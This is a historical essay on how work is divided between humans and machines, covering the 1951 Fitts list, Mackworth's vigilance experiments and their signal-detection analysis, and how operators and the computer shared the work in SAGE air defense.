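# Function allocation between humans and machines, from the Fitts list to the ironies of automation

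## Dividing work between people and machines, and the first experiments on keeping watch

Function allocation is the design decision about which of a system's functions to give to people and which to machines. It is part of human factors, the applied science of fitting machines and jobs to human abilities and limits, which its practitioners in the 1950s called human engineering. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, date research on the subject from a 1951 report on air traffic control. The report's eleven statements about what people and machines each did better became known as the Fitts list, after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts. Designers face the decision again whenever machines improve, because the earlier division of work may no longer be suitable.

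A function is a piece of work that has to get done, whether by a person or a machine. Landing an aircraft involves at least four: sensing the aircraft's height, speed and position relative to the runway; deciding whether to continue the approach and on what path; acting on that decision by moving the control surfaces and the throttles; and checking that the aircraft is doing what the decision called for. A pilot landing by eye performs all four. An autopilot that follows a radio beam down to the runway takes over the sensing, the acting and most of the moment-to-moment deciding, which leaves the pilot mainly with the checking.

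*Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (de Winter and Hancock, 2021) describes how human factors became a recognised discipline during the Second World War, in response to the rapid arrival of equipment such as radar and sonar. Anti-aircraft gunners could not track fast aircraft, and pilots made serious errors when landing from cluttered cockpits. Roscoe (1997), an early member of the field, describes one cockpit case in his memoir of it, *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*. In 1943 the US Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, why the crews of three types of aircraft so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On a fourth type, the C-47, they were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. Chapanis had a small rubber-tired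 wheel fixed to one control and a wedge to the other, and the mistake stopped. Roscoe writes largely from memory, so "never" and "stopped" may be slight overstatements. The lasting lesson was that accident reports had blamed pilots for a fault in the design.

In Britain, the psychologist Sir Frederic Bartlett led an applied psychology unit at Cambridge that began work on aircraft and armoured vehicles in 1939. Bartlett and his colleague Norman Mackworth studied visibility in the control rooms of Fighter Command, the Royal Air Force's air defence branch. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry *Mackworth, N. H* dates the study to 1950. By then, according to the unit's annual report, MRC CBU's *Progress Report 1949-1950*, Mackworth was testing the speed and accuracy of decisions in simulated air traffic control. In the United States, the Army Air Forces had set up a psychology branch at Wright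 Field in August 1945 and put Fitts in charge of its 56 people.

### Three rules for dividing the work

Chapanis assumed that a pilot would move the levers. Once engineers can automate a function, they need a way to decide whether they should, and three rules for deciding this recur.

One rule is to give each function to whoever does it better. De Winter and Dodou take this to be the literal reading of the Fitts list, in which machines get the functions they do better and the operator gets the others. For example, an instrument measures height if it is more precise than the eye, and the pilot decides whether to land if the pilot is better at judging whether a half-seen shape on the runway is a truck. The rule requires a comparison for every function, and critics have pointed out that it doesn't settle cases where both do equally well or neither does well.

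Under the leftover principle, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, without comparing people with machines. The operator gets the functions that nobody worked out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automated ones, whether or not people are good at these tasks.

A designer can also choose the cheapest mix that does the job. Roscoe describes something close to this as the normal method of engineering psychologists. They start from the goal of the system, work backward to the conditions it requires, and predict whether automation or a person would perform each function more reliably and economically. Under this rule, the worse performer may still get a function if it costs less. For example, a pilot who has to be in the cockpit anyway costs little extra as a lookout. De Winter and Dodou note that Fitts and his co-authors recognised that cost, technical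 feasibility, training and the upkeep of skills could all affect the choice.

As machines improve, the rules transfer functions to them at different times, and none guarantees people a fixed share of the work. If functions are assigned by performance, a machine takes one over when it becomes better at it than a person. Under the leftover principle, this happens sooner, as soon as a machine can do the function at all. If functions are assigned by cost, the timing also depends on wages and equipment prices, and people may keep a function long after a machine has become better at it.

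In economics, a party has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better than the other party. For example, an autopilot that holds the runway's centreline more closely than any pilot has an absolute advantage in that task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than the other party would. A party that is worse at everything can therefore still have a comparative advantage in something.

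The 1951 list compares absolute ability. One column lists the ways humans appear to "surpass" the machines of the day, and the other lists the ways machines appear to surpass humans. People often mistakenly describe it as a list of comparative advantages. The distinction matters because better machines can eliminate every absolute advantage in the human column but cannot eliminate comparative advantage in the same way, though they may make it worth very little.

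### Mackworth's clock

When machines take over other functions, checking tends to stay with people, so much depends on how well they do it. The first systematic evidence came from radar. During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the observers were extensively trained and had obvious reasons to care, yet they missed more blips the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Mackworth took it on. Shalev (2022) explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that the practical question was how long a radar operator's shift should be.

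Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar scope, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a white face with no numbers or marks. According to See (2014) in *Vigilance*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories on the work of sentries, the pointer moved 0.3 inch every second and occasionally jumped 0.6 inch instead. The observer's only task was to press a key at each double jump. Shalev puts the rate at 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. In a two-hour watch the pointer moved 7,200 times.

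Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Others watched for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. In another version of the two-hour watch, people had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert and to expect more signals there.

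Detection fell after the first half-hour, even though nothing in the task was difficult. Shalev calls the fall drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline over the rest of the two hours. The initial drop meant roughly one more miss in every dozen signals, which would have mattered to a patrol that might pass only one submarine.

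The half-hour rest brought a full recovery. Waiting for the telephone made people perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message arrived. The danger-zone warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, add that telling people how they were doing reduced or removed the decline, while urging them to be especially attentive did not. The telephone message both interrupted people and appealed for effort, so either could explain the improvement. The failure of the danger-zone warning suggests that the interruption helped, rather than the appeal.

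### How large the decrement is, and what causes it

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this fall in the detection of rare signals during a watch, and many laboratories have reproduced the effect. Its size varies considerably. Klein and Feltmate reprint three typical curves from different laboratories. One falls from near 85 percent of signals detected to about 75, and the other two fall from around 70 to slightly above 50. The timing varies less. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

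An observer may miss more signals for quite different reasons, and since the early 1960s researchers have used signal detection theory to separate them. The theory supposes that every event, signal or not, gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The criterion, c, is a measure of how much evidence the observer demands before pressing the key. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. With z(p) as the point on a standard normal curve below which a proportion p lies,

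d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

If an observer's hits fall from 80 to 70 percent and false alarms fall from 5 to 2.5 percent, d′ stays at about 2.5 while c rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If hits fall by the same amount but false alarms stay at 5 percent, d′ drops to about 2.2, and the observer appears to have lost some of that ability.

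Researchers have argued about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found lost sensitivity. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explains at least part of the decrement. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues shifted the emphasis to sensitivity, which declined in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions they pooled from 42 studies. The mean effect size was 0.73 and the median was 0.55.

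In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues objected that much of this loss could be an artifact. Many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. F then has no room to fall, so when people become more reluctant to respond, the formula gives a lower d′. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they mixed in words for creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to only the targets and these lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artifacts occur, but they agree with critics that Thomson's group passed over large parts of the literature, and they think rejecting sensitivity loss altogether is unwarranted.

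Inattention is another possible cause. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while, and in the totals this resembles a mixture of the other two causes. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence for all three in 2021, but another group applied their method to a larger set of data and found lapses of attention rather than a loss of sensitivity.

Researchers also disagree about why any of this happens. See gives the broadest support to resource theory, which holds that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the observer can restore it. A. Craig's older proposal is that people begin by expecting too many signals, find that few come, and report signals less often to match. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. If Craig is right, observers are correctly learning that signals are rare, but reporting less often is a bad response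 where a single miss could be a disaster. Klein and Feltmate doubt that one explanation will ever cover everything, and the evidence seems to support them.

See reviews several realistic studies and finds no significant departure from the laboratory results. In one, 42 working closed-circuit television operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants; about 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60 percent in the second. In another study, researchers inserted simulated aircraft into the live picture at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, and found no overall decline with time on task, only a decline on the midnight shift. See counts this as consistent with the laboratory work, but it seems more to limit how far the laboratory results apply. Some laboratory tasks with many sources to monitor have also shown little or no decrement over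 several hours, though people still missed signals throughout.

For function allocation, the rarity of signals may matter more than the length of the watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals come less often. For someone supervising an automatic system, the signals are the system's failures, which become rarer as the system improves. Mackworth's observers had a signal every couple of minutes, while the supervisor of a good autopilot might wait months for one. Improving the machine therefore makes the supervisor's job harder, even if the supervisor checks it just as often. Later cockpit experiments measured the tendency to check a reliable machine less.

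Roscoe describes one response, which is to have machines monitor people instead, since people are poor watchkeepers and tend to forget things. Roscoe says this idea was once radical but had become a cornerstone of system design by 1997. The approach follows from the first allocation rule wherever a machine monitors better than a person, but someone still has to notice when the monitoring machine fails.

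## The 1951 air traffic control report and its list

The idea of machines monitoring people, which Roscoe remembered as once radical, was in print by March 1951. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) presented it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report to the Air Navigation Development Board, the American agency that was planning a new national system for guiding aircraft and keeping them apart. The idea appears four pages before the Fitts list, the eleven statements that later engineers copied.

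In March, Aviation Week (1948) reported strong support for a fifteen-year, $1,112,800,000 programme of electronic airways and traffic control. According to the magazine, the Commerce and Defense Departments had agreed by the end of May on a board to develop it. The existing arrangements could not cope with heavy traffic. Fitts and colleagues describe aircraft reaching a busy airport from many directions and then having to share one runway. Controllers held the arrivals in stacks, usually moving one aircraft at a time from one altitude to the next, and delays occasionally ran to several hours.

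Engineers were already asking how much of this work a computer could do. In *The Application of a High-Speed Digital Computer to the Present-Day Air Traffic*, Israel (1952) considered how to mechanize the existing control system without changing its basic philosophy. Israel had submitted the work as a master's thesis in May 1951, two months after the psychologists delivered their report.

### Ten psychologists and a research plan

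Morris Viteles, who chaired the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, first discussed the project in December 1949 with Fitts and with Dean Brimhall of the Civil Aeronautics Administration. The Board funded the project, and the Council contracted with the research foundation of Ohio State University, where Fitts had his laboratory. Ten psychologists from eight laboratories wrote the text. Chapanis, who had solved the problem of the wheels and flaps in 1943, was now at Johns Hopkins University with W. R. Garner and J. W. Gebhard. F. C. Frick and W. F. Grether came from Air Force laboratories. The others were Fitts, E. B. Newman of Harvard, W. E. Kappauf of Princeton, R. H. Henneman of Virginia and A. C. Williams, Jr., of Illinois.

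The group met through the summer of 1950, visited manufacturers and control centres, and collected the opinions of sixty controllers. They wrote the first draft in ten days at the end of August and revised it three times, with comments from more than twenty-five outside experts. Fitts explained in the preface that the group didn't want to credit chapters to individuals and didn't think it possible, so nobody can say whether he drafted the list named after him.

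The 84-page report was mainly a research plan. The Board had to choose which studies to fund, and Fitts and colleagues thought human engineering could also help with the earlier choice of which equipment to develop. That choice depended on the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" They believed designers had few rules for answering it, and they made measuring the relative abilities of humans and machines the first of their nine research objectives. The list was a stopgap that set down what psychologists thought they knew before anyone had done that research.

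### Four possible systems

The comparison of people and machines is in the third chapter, which is only seven pages long. The group began the chapter by sketching four systems that the Board might build.

Under fully automatic control there would be no human operators, and human engineering would deal only with problems of production and maintenance. Under automatic control with human monitoring, machines would direct the traffic while people watched, maintained the equipment and took over if it failed. The group cited the dial telephone exchange as an example of why someone might always have to be there, because its tubes burned out and its relays needed replacing. In a semi-automatic system, machines would do most of the work, but people would routinely perform certain critical functions that required reasoning, planning and judgment. The last possibility resembled the control rooms of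 1950, in that people would still read displays, make decisions and issue instructions, but they would have much better computers, displays and communication links to help them.

Some aids of this last kind already existed. A pilot landing on instruments had to cross-check the aircraft's heading against its deviation from the approach path and work out which heading to fly. Two of them made this easier while leaving the pilot to fly the aircraft. In one, a radar operator on the ground followed the aircraft and radioed headings and rates of descent to the pilot. The other was an airborne computer called the Zero Reader, which showed the pilot what changes of bank and pitch to make from moment to moment.

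Fitts and colleagues said that the four systems illustrated a range and were not all equally feasible or desirable. De Winter and Dodou see them as an early version of levels of automation, a scale from full human control to full machine control with shared arrangements between. That seems fair, although the group classified whole systems, and a designer could fully automate some functions of a control room and leave others manual. In the summary at the front of the report, Fitts and colleagues reduced the four possibilities to the choice on which the Board most needed advice, between automatic control with a person serving chiefly as a monitor and human control with good equipment.

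### The eleven statements

To help with this, the group compared what people and machines could do. They began by cautioning that any list of human advantages had to carry the reservation that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Their statements, slightly shortened, are listed below. Entries in the same row are not pairs.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
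|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
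| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The entry on detection came from research on sensory thresholds, the smallest amounts of energy a person can notice. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. It can also see a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile, where the wire's width spans less than one second of arc. The ear can almost detect the random collisions of air molecules, and no microphone of the time was as efficient with such faint sounds. But the group noted that engineers could build instruments to respond to wavelengths outside the range of human eyes and ears.

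The group illustrated pattern perception with the example of recognizing one's own car. Owners seldom have trouble telling their car from others, even though the light, the viewing angle and the amount of dust are hardly ever the same twice. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization. People do the same with abstract shapes, recognizing a triangle whatever its proportions. The group concluded that a controller could quickly assess a complicated situation if the equipment showed it as a picture or a familiar pattern.

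The group argued that people were more flexible because a machine would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, while a person working on a hard problem might try many others. They connected judgment with memory, since an experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency can draw on similar cases, including some known only by hearsay. The machines of 1951 had memories but were poor at this selective recall, so the group thought people would be needed to the extent that designers failed to reduce all operations to "logical, pre-set procedures". They described induction as the step from a mass of observations to a new principle, and their example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. Working out the later refinements was largely deduction, which computers already did faster and more accurately.

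Several entries in the machine column are based on human limits. Even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal. In a 1947 experiment, J. L. Milton and others blindfolded pilots in flight and disoriented them, then let them see either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. An autopilot would have responded much sooner than the pilots, who took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they used the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they looked outside.

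People also have trouble erasing what they have just held in mind. It can be hard to tell whether they noticed a fact, so controllers often asked pilots to confirm critical information. The group described a person using his highest intellectual abilities as "essentially a one-channel computer". People can do several well-practised things at once, but they may be switching quickly between them. The only way around this limit on attention was to add more people.

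The group admitted that the evidence was uneven, and that some of their answers were little better than informed opinion. The two columns also differ in how long their entries could last. The machine column rests partly on human limits, such as reaction time and one-channel attention, which better machines do not change. Much of the human column records what engineers had so far failed to build. No instrument matched human versatility in perceiving patterns, no machine had the kind of judgment the group described, and nobody had made one that reasoned inductively. A single invention could remove any of these entries, and nothing in the chapter suggests a way for people to gain new ones.

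The 1951 report contains two slightly different versions of the list. The summary at the front lists the human abilities as detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage, induction and "memory". It omits judgment, and memory overlaps with long-term storage. This is probably due to careless condensing, since the chapter discusses judgment and selective recall under one heading and attributes judgment largely to memory. The summary also splits speed and power into two items, which makes twelve in all. An official who read only the summary would not have seen judgment in the comparison, although it is the ability that people most often cite as a reason for keeping a human in charge.

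### What the group said about monitoring

The list has no entry for monitoring, but Fitts and colleagues discussed it before they compared any abilities, and they had stronger views on it than on most of the list's eleven statements.

The 1951 report concluded from Mackworth's experiments that people who have little to do for long periods become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm could regain the attention of a person monitoring the equipment when it failed, but that person might still react badly. To make sensible decisions in an emergency, a controller has to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time beforehand. Someone monitoring an automatic system would therefore have to stay alert and well informed all the time, in what the report called "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for staying alert. Later researchers describe operators as out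 of the loop when they have lost this understanding because a machine has been running the process. "Ironies of Automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983, centers on the same difficulty.

The group proposed reversing the roles. Railways had long relied on people to keep trains moving and mainly on automatic machines to prevent collisions. In air traffic control, similar equipment could prevent a pilot or controller from breaking a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A person would still direct the traffic, and the machine would intervene only to block a dangerous mistake.

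This was a general rule with possible exceptions. People already monitored electrical substations, and the group accepted that people might be more dependable than machines in special cases. The group also expected pilots and controllers to keep spending part of their time checking instruments, so it asked for research on displays that would make an abnormal reading easy to spot.

In his foreword, Viteles said he did not expect every reader to agree with the conclusions, and gave the example of the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines. He did not reject this view, but he thought researchers had the means to settle the matter "on factual grounds". Fitts's group also called the claim a hypothesis that needed testing, and suggested surveys of power plants and military lookout posts. The committee was already interested in the subject. The Online Books Page lists a report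 that Fitts and Bryce Hartman wrote for the committee in 1950 on ways to study alertness in aviation personnel.

The caution was reasonable because Mackworth's clock test was very different from following traffic around an airport, and later studies of working monitors gave mixed results. However, the argument about taking over doesn't depend on how fast attention fades, because a monitor who hears every alarm but has not been following the traffic is still unprepared to direct it.

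### Keeping people busy and in practice

The group drew two conclusions from the trouble with monitoring and considered both well supported. The first was that human tasks should keep people active, because active people stay alert, keep up with the situation and maintain their proficiency. The second was that the tasks should be interesting in themselves, though the group knew of no simple set of rules for making them so. These requirements can conflict with dividing work by ability alone. If a machine is better than people at every routine part of a job, giving it all those parts may leave the person with long idle stretches and an occasional emergency.

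The group was less confident about overload. When too many calls came in during a disaster, automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in cases where, according to informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The group called any generalization from this highly problematical, but it led them to recommend testing systems to the point of breakdown. A system that does slightly better than another in light traffic may fail entirely in heavy traffic while the other still handles some of the load, and a comparison made only under normal conditions would then favour the system that fails.

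Automation could also cause deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would give them practice. The group warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control, and that routine use of automatic landing equipment could similarly reduce skill in manual landings. Training for emergencies would then become harder.

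A change of equipment could also interfere with learning, even when no machine took over the assistant's work. In most control centres, the new boards for tracking flights were arranged in a way that kept the assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. Assistants had learned on the job with the older boards, but they picked up so little with the new ones that the Civil Aeronautics Administration faced the prospect of setting up special schools.

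The group also did not expect automation to eliminate human error. People would still have to maintain, calibrate and check the equipment, and a wrong adjustment could have consequences similar to those of an operating error. The group thought there was probably one combination of people and machines that would maximize efficiency for a fixed sum of money. Finding it requires comparing whole systems, and the eleven statements don't provide that comparison.

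### How the list travelled without the warnings

Most later engineers saw the list on its own, perhaps partly because of the layout. All eleven numbered statements are on the lower part of page 10, and the paragraph that repeats the warning about monitoring is at the top of page 11. The other cautions are scattered through the chapter. A reader could copy the list into a textbook without copying any of the cautions.

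De Winter and Dodou attribute much of the list's success to its simplicity. It has no equations or interconnected functions, and it states directly whether humans or machines do a task better. Many later methods, such as flow charts, list what a designer should consider but not what to automate. The 1951 warnings have the same drawback. The group wrote that "great caution" is necessary before relying on a human monitor, but it had no figure for how much monitoring is too much, so designers still have to decide that themselves.

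Repetition also helped reduce the report to its list. The nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", first appeared in 1970 and refers only to the comparison. In a later review of allocation methods, BioTechnology, Inc. described the 1951 contribution as a table of differing capabilities to support decisions about automation, then discussed the more elaborate lists that others had since proposed. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review that found the list and its variants still the most widely used technique for allocating functions, and they agree with the complaint that people cite the report far more often than they read it. Roboticists still use the list as a starting point, as Mol, Prendergast and colleagues do in *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025).

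De Winter and Dodou want the 1951 group credited with anticipating, by decades, the problems that engineers now associate with Bainbridge. Their case is strong on monitoring and emergency takeover, because the group explained the difficulty step by step and proposed a different division of work in response. Their case is weaker on lost skill. The group named the danger in a passage of a few sentences, but added that they had not considered the problem directly. They did not say how quickly skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

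In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, Fitts reasoned that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they will have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should then be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better. He attributed the lack of any such machine to ignorance of psychology. On this view, every human advantage in the 1951 list is provisional. De Winter and Dodou reply that the group behind the list recognized some human abilities as impossible to describe mechanically, but the group said only that nobody had yet built a machine with those abilities.

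In 1962, Fitts wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

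## SAGE air defense and how operators and a computer shared the work

David Israel's 1951 thesis considered how a computer might mechanize existing air traffic control. He soon turned to air defense and led the programming of the Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for experiments in which it tracked aircraft by radar and guided a fighter toward one of them. Those experiments led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force used from 1958 to watch for Soviet bombers and direct weapons against them. SAGE fits the 1951 report's description of a semi-automatic system.

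### Why plotting by hand was too slow

SAGE replaced an air defense system that dated from the Second World War. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by the engineer who directed much of SAGE's programming, describes how operators at each radar station watched for blips on a scope and reported aircraft by telephone to neighbouring stations. Others stood on scaffolding behind a large plexiglass board and marked the aircraft on it in grease pencil. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, a committee under the MIT physicist George Valley examined this system and called it "lame, purblind and idiot-like".

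In December 1957, three of SAGE's designers, Robert Everett, Charles Zraket and Herbert Benington, described the faults of the manual air defense system to a computer conference. The manual system could handle too few aircraft, it was too slow to detect and intercept them, and commanders could coordinate a battle over only a small area. Their paper is in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1958).

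The new design divided the country into sectors, each with a direction center that collected data from all the sector's radars. The designers expected about thirty centers. The Boston sector stretched from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each center, most of them at consoles connected to a computing system with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. Surveillance, identification, weapons control and command each had a separate room, and one room could hold 50 operators. Visitors to the centers received a slightly different version of the paper, *Sage*, by Everett, Zraket and Benington, with the same figures for staff and equipment.

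### One aircraft, from radar to interception

An aircraft reflects several pulses as a radar beam sweeps past, but waves and clouds produce echoes too. In another paper in the Institute of Radio Engineers volume, engineers from the Burroughs Corporation explain how their equipment at the radar site told aircraft from other echoes. It stored the echoes from a fixed number of recent pulses, counted how many came from the same distance, and reported a target when the count reached a preset threshold. This threshold works like an observer's criterion in signal detection theory, since a low one lets in false targets and a high one misses faint aircraft. The equipment then sent the target's distance and bearing to the direction center by telephone line. In the manual system, a person had picked out targets by watching a scope, a task much like the one at which Mackworth's observers got worse within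 half an hour.

A person at the radar site still had to measure the aircraft's height. When the direction center requested a height, the equipment aimed a second radar toward the aircraft and showed an operator which target to measure. The operator measured the height, and the equipment sent it back.

The central computer put reports from every radar onto one map and matched them with the aircraft it was already tracking. The radars' coverage overlapped, so several might report the same aircraft at different times, and the program had to combine their reports into one track. Operators in the surveillance room supervised the tracking and could assign a track to a colleague for special monitoring. Everett and colleagues thought people could recognize certain patterns in the radar data faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the time.

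Automatic tracking also created a new kind of error. When the first center opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, the program created more than one track for each aircraft. Jacobs and a colleague flew there and found two causes. The survey data for the radars' positions was wrong, and a correction had a plus sign where it needed a minus, which doubled a small error in angle instead of removing it. An operator could see the extra track, but only people who knew the design in detail could find the cause.

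Each operator had a 19-inch screen showing a map with the tracks and other information needed for that operator's job. The computer renewed the displays every two and a half seconds. Operators could request more information, and the computer could force urgent items onto the screen. Some consoles had a smaller screen for text, such as the weather at an airfield or the reason the computer had rejected an instruction. Because the program selected what to display, operators didn't have to search through everything the computer stored, but they could judge only what the program showed them or let them request.

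Operators could point a light gun at the screen to tell the computer which aircraft they meant. In the experimental system that preceded SAGE, according to Jacobs, the operator held the gun over a blip and pressed the trigger, and when the screen next lit up at that spot, a photocell in the gun sent a signal. The computer could then attach an identity, altitude or other information to that blip. The operator picked out the aircraft by eye and the computer supplied its coordinates, so nobody had to read a position off the screen and type it in.

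The next step was to identify the aircraft. The computer received flight plans for expected friendly traffic and processed them to help the identification operators. An aircraft whose track matched no plan might be a bomber or an airliner off course. Everett and colleagues listed identification among the tactical judgments that required an operator. They did not explain why, but one likely reason is that a missing flight plan has many innocent explanations, and a program could check only the ones its programmers had thought of.

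If the operators judged the aircraft hostile, an officer decided whether to commit a weapon, and which one. The computer kept track of which fighters and missiles were available and could display predicted points of interception.

Once the officer had done so, the computer calculated the course that would bring the interceptor to its target. It had to finish within seconds because both aircraft were moving. The designers planned to send these instructions to the interceptor automatically, but according to Jacobs, SAGE at first used the manual system's voice radio. An operator who reads a computer's figures to a pilot is doing a job the equipment cannot do. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider criticized semi-automatic systems for using people this way.

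Everett and colleagues warned that a sector would have no air defense if its computing system stopped. Each center therefore backed up its computer with a second, identical one rather than with people. The active computer copied changes in the air picture to the other several times a minute. If a whole center failed, neighboring centers could extend their areas to cover its sector. The 1951 report had described people taking over from a failed machine, but in SAGE, operators would have had to return to the methods that had already proved too slow.

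### How the designers arrived at the split

Everett and colleagues justified assigning work to operators by comparing people's abilities with the computer's. They wrote that many tasks "are better performed by the man", and their main examples, recognizing patterns and exercising judgment, are also in the human column of the Fitts list. However, they reported no test comparing people with computers, and the five works they cited are all about computing and radar equipment.

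Benington gave a different reason in the discussion after the talk, which the Institute of Radio Engineers printed with the paper. An audience member asked whether the computer could take over the manual functions if air traffic became faster. Benington replied that the designers had mostly automated existing procedures rather than reinventing air defense. In theory SAGE could commit weapons automatically, but the designers had felt that this "should primarily remain a human decision" in the initial design. He called this conservatism and said it was common among new users of computers. Several groups were studying which parts of SAGE to automate further and which to make more manual, but he could not give examples because of military secrecy.

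Experiments at the University of Illinois support Benington's claim that automatic commitment was possible, at least in easy conditions. Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960), in *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System*, worked with a different, simulated system called Cornfield. An earlier experiment had found that it generally performed very well whether or not people intervened. Sinaiko and Shpiner then let the computer evaluate threats, choose interceptors and guide them without help. With six interceptors against up to 37 aircraft, it stopped every attacker. When 60 aircraft all headed for the defended area, about a third got through. The simulated radar signals were strong and free of noise, and the computer counted a kill whenever an interceptor came within five miles of its target. The results are therefore weak evidence about identification, or about a battle in which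 the enemy tries to hide.

The engineers divided the work between operators and the computer with input from Air Force officers. According to Jacobs, staff of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which designed SAGE, worked with the officers on an operational plan and then on twenty operational specifications. These defined what operators would see, what they could do about it and how the computer would respond. Jacobs told the commander of the reviewing officers that they could veto the laboratory's proposals but not direct them.

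The designers of a rival system at the University of Michigan wanted operators to do the tracking because they believed the human eye was better at distinguishing aircraft from noise. Operators would use a ball to move a cursor over each blip, and a small computer would predict where the next blip would appear. The Air Force chose MIT's plan in 1953. Jacobs attributes the decision partly to MIT's live demonstrations, which Michigan could not match, and partly to the tactics of MIT's president, who offered to withdraw if the Air Force had already decided on Michigan. MIT's plan also combined data from overlapping radars. Jacobs was on the winning side and admits that retelling these events has altered his memory of them, but he does not claim that anyone had settled whether the eye was better.

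Programming constraints also limited the computer's share of the work. The main program had to complete its cycle in about 17 seconds, roughly the time a long-range radar took to turn once. When the team added up how long each procedure would take, they found that the computer could not follow as many aircraft as they had planned. They rewrote some sections, cut some functions drastically and dropped others. In a 1956 talk to colleagues, Jacobs compared the cuts to buying a Ford instead of a Lincoln Continental. Even with the cuts, the program was about a year late. The team had once thought 10 or 15 programmers could write it, but they eventually asked for more than 200 new ones.

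Programming was a small part of SAGE's cost. *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the company that took over the programming, puts that company's share at about 2 percent of a total of some $8 billion. The scarce resources were computer time, memory and programmers. These limits kept some functions off the computer, which the team could assign to operators or drop.

The leftover principle therefore explains only part of the split. The designers began with the jobs in a manual center and automated what they could program in time, but they left committing weapons to people even though they believed a computer could do it. This choice had wide influence because SAGE became a model for other systems. Volmar's history of these systems, *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), describes SAGE's computers as assisting human operators. Volmar counts nearly two dozen command and control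 systems that the Air Force began developing in the late 1950s and traces most of them to SAGE.

### How much a crew could improve

While engineers were designing SAGE to relieve the manual centers, psychologists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were studying how much a manual crew could handle. In Santa Monica, California, John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman, with the mathematician Allen Newell, built a copy of the direction center at Tacoma, Washington, and ran four experiments in it between 1952 and 1954.

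F. N. Marzocco's 1956 internal history of the work appears in *Some Documents of Historical Interest*, from the System Development Corporation (SDC), the company that grew out of this group. The first crew was 28 college students, who worked from February to June 1952. Air Force crews took part in the other experiments. The second crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks, and the last experiment took two weeks. *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) gives rounder figures of about forty men and six weeks for each experiment.

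The crews sat in front of imitation radar scopes, which Baum describes as backlit boxes containing a roll of printed paper that advanced every thirty seconds to represent another radar sweep. Calculating machines produced the patterns for about 800 flights in each exercise. The researchers gradually made the exercises harder. After the exercises, they told the crew how it had done as a whole, without grading or criticizing individuals.

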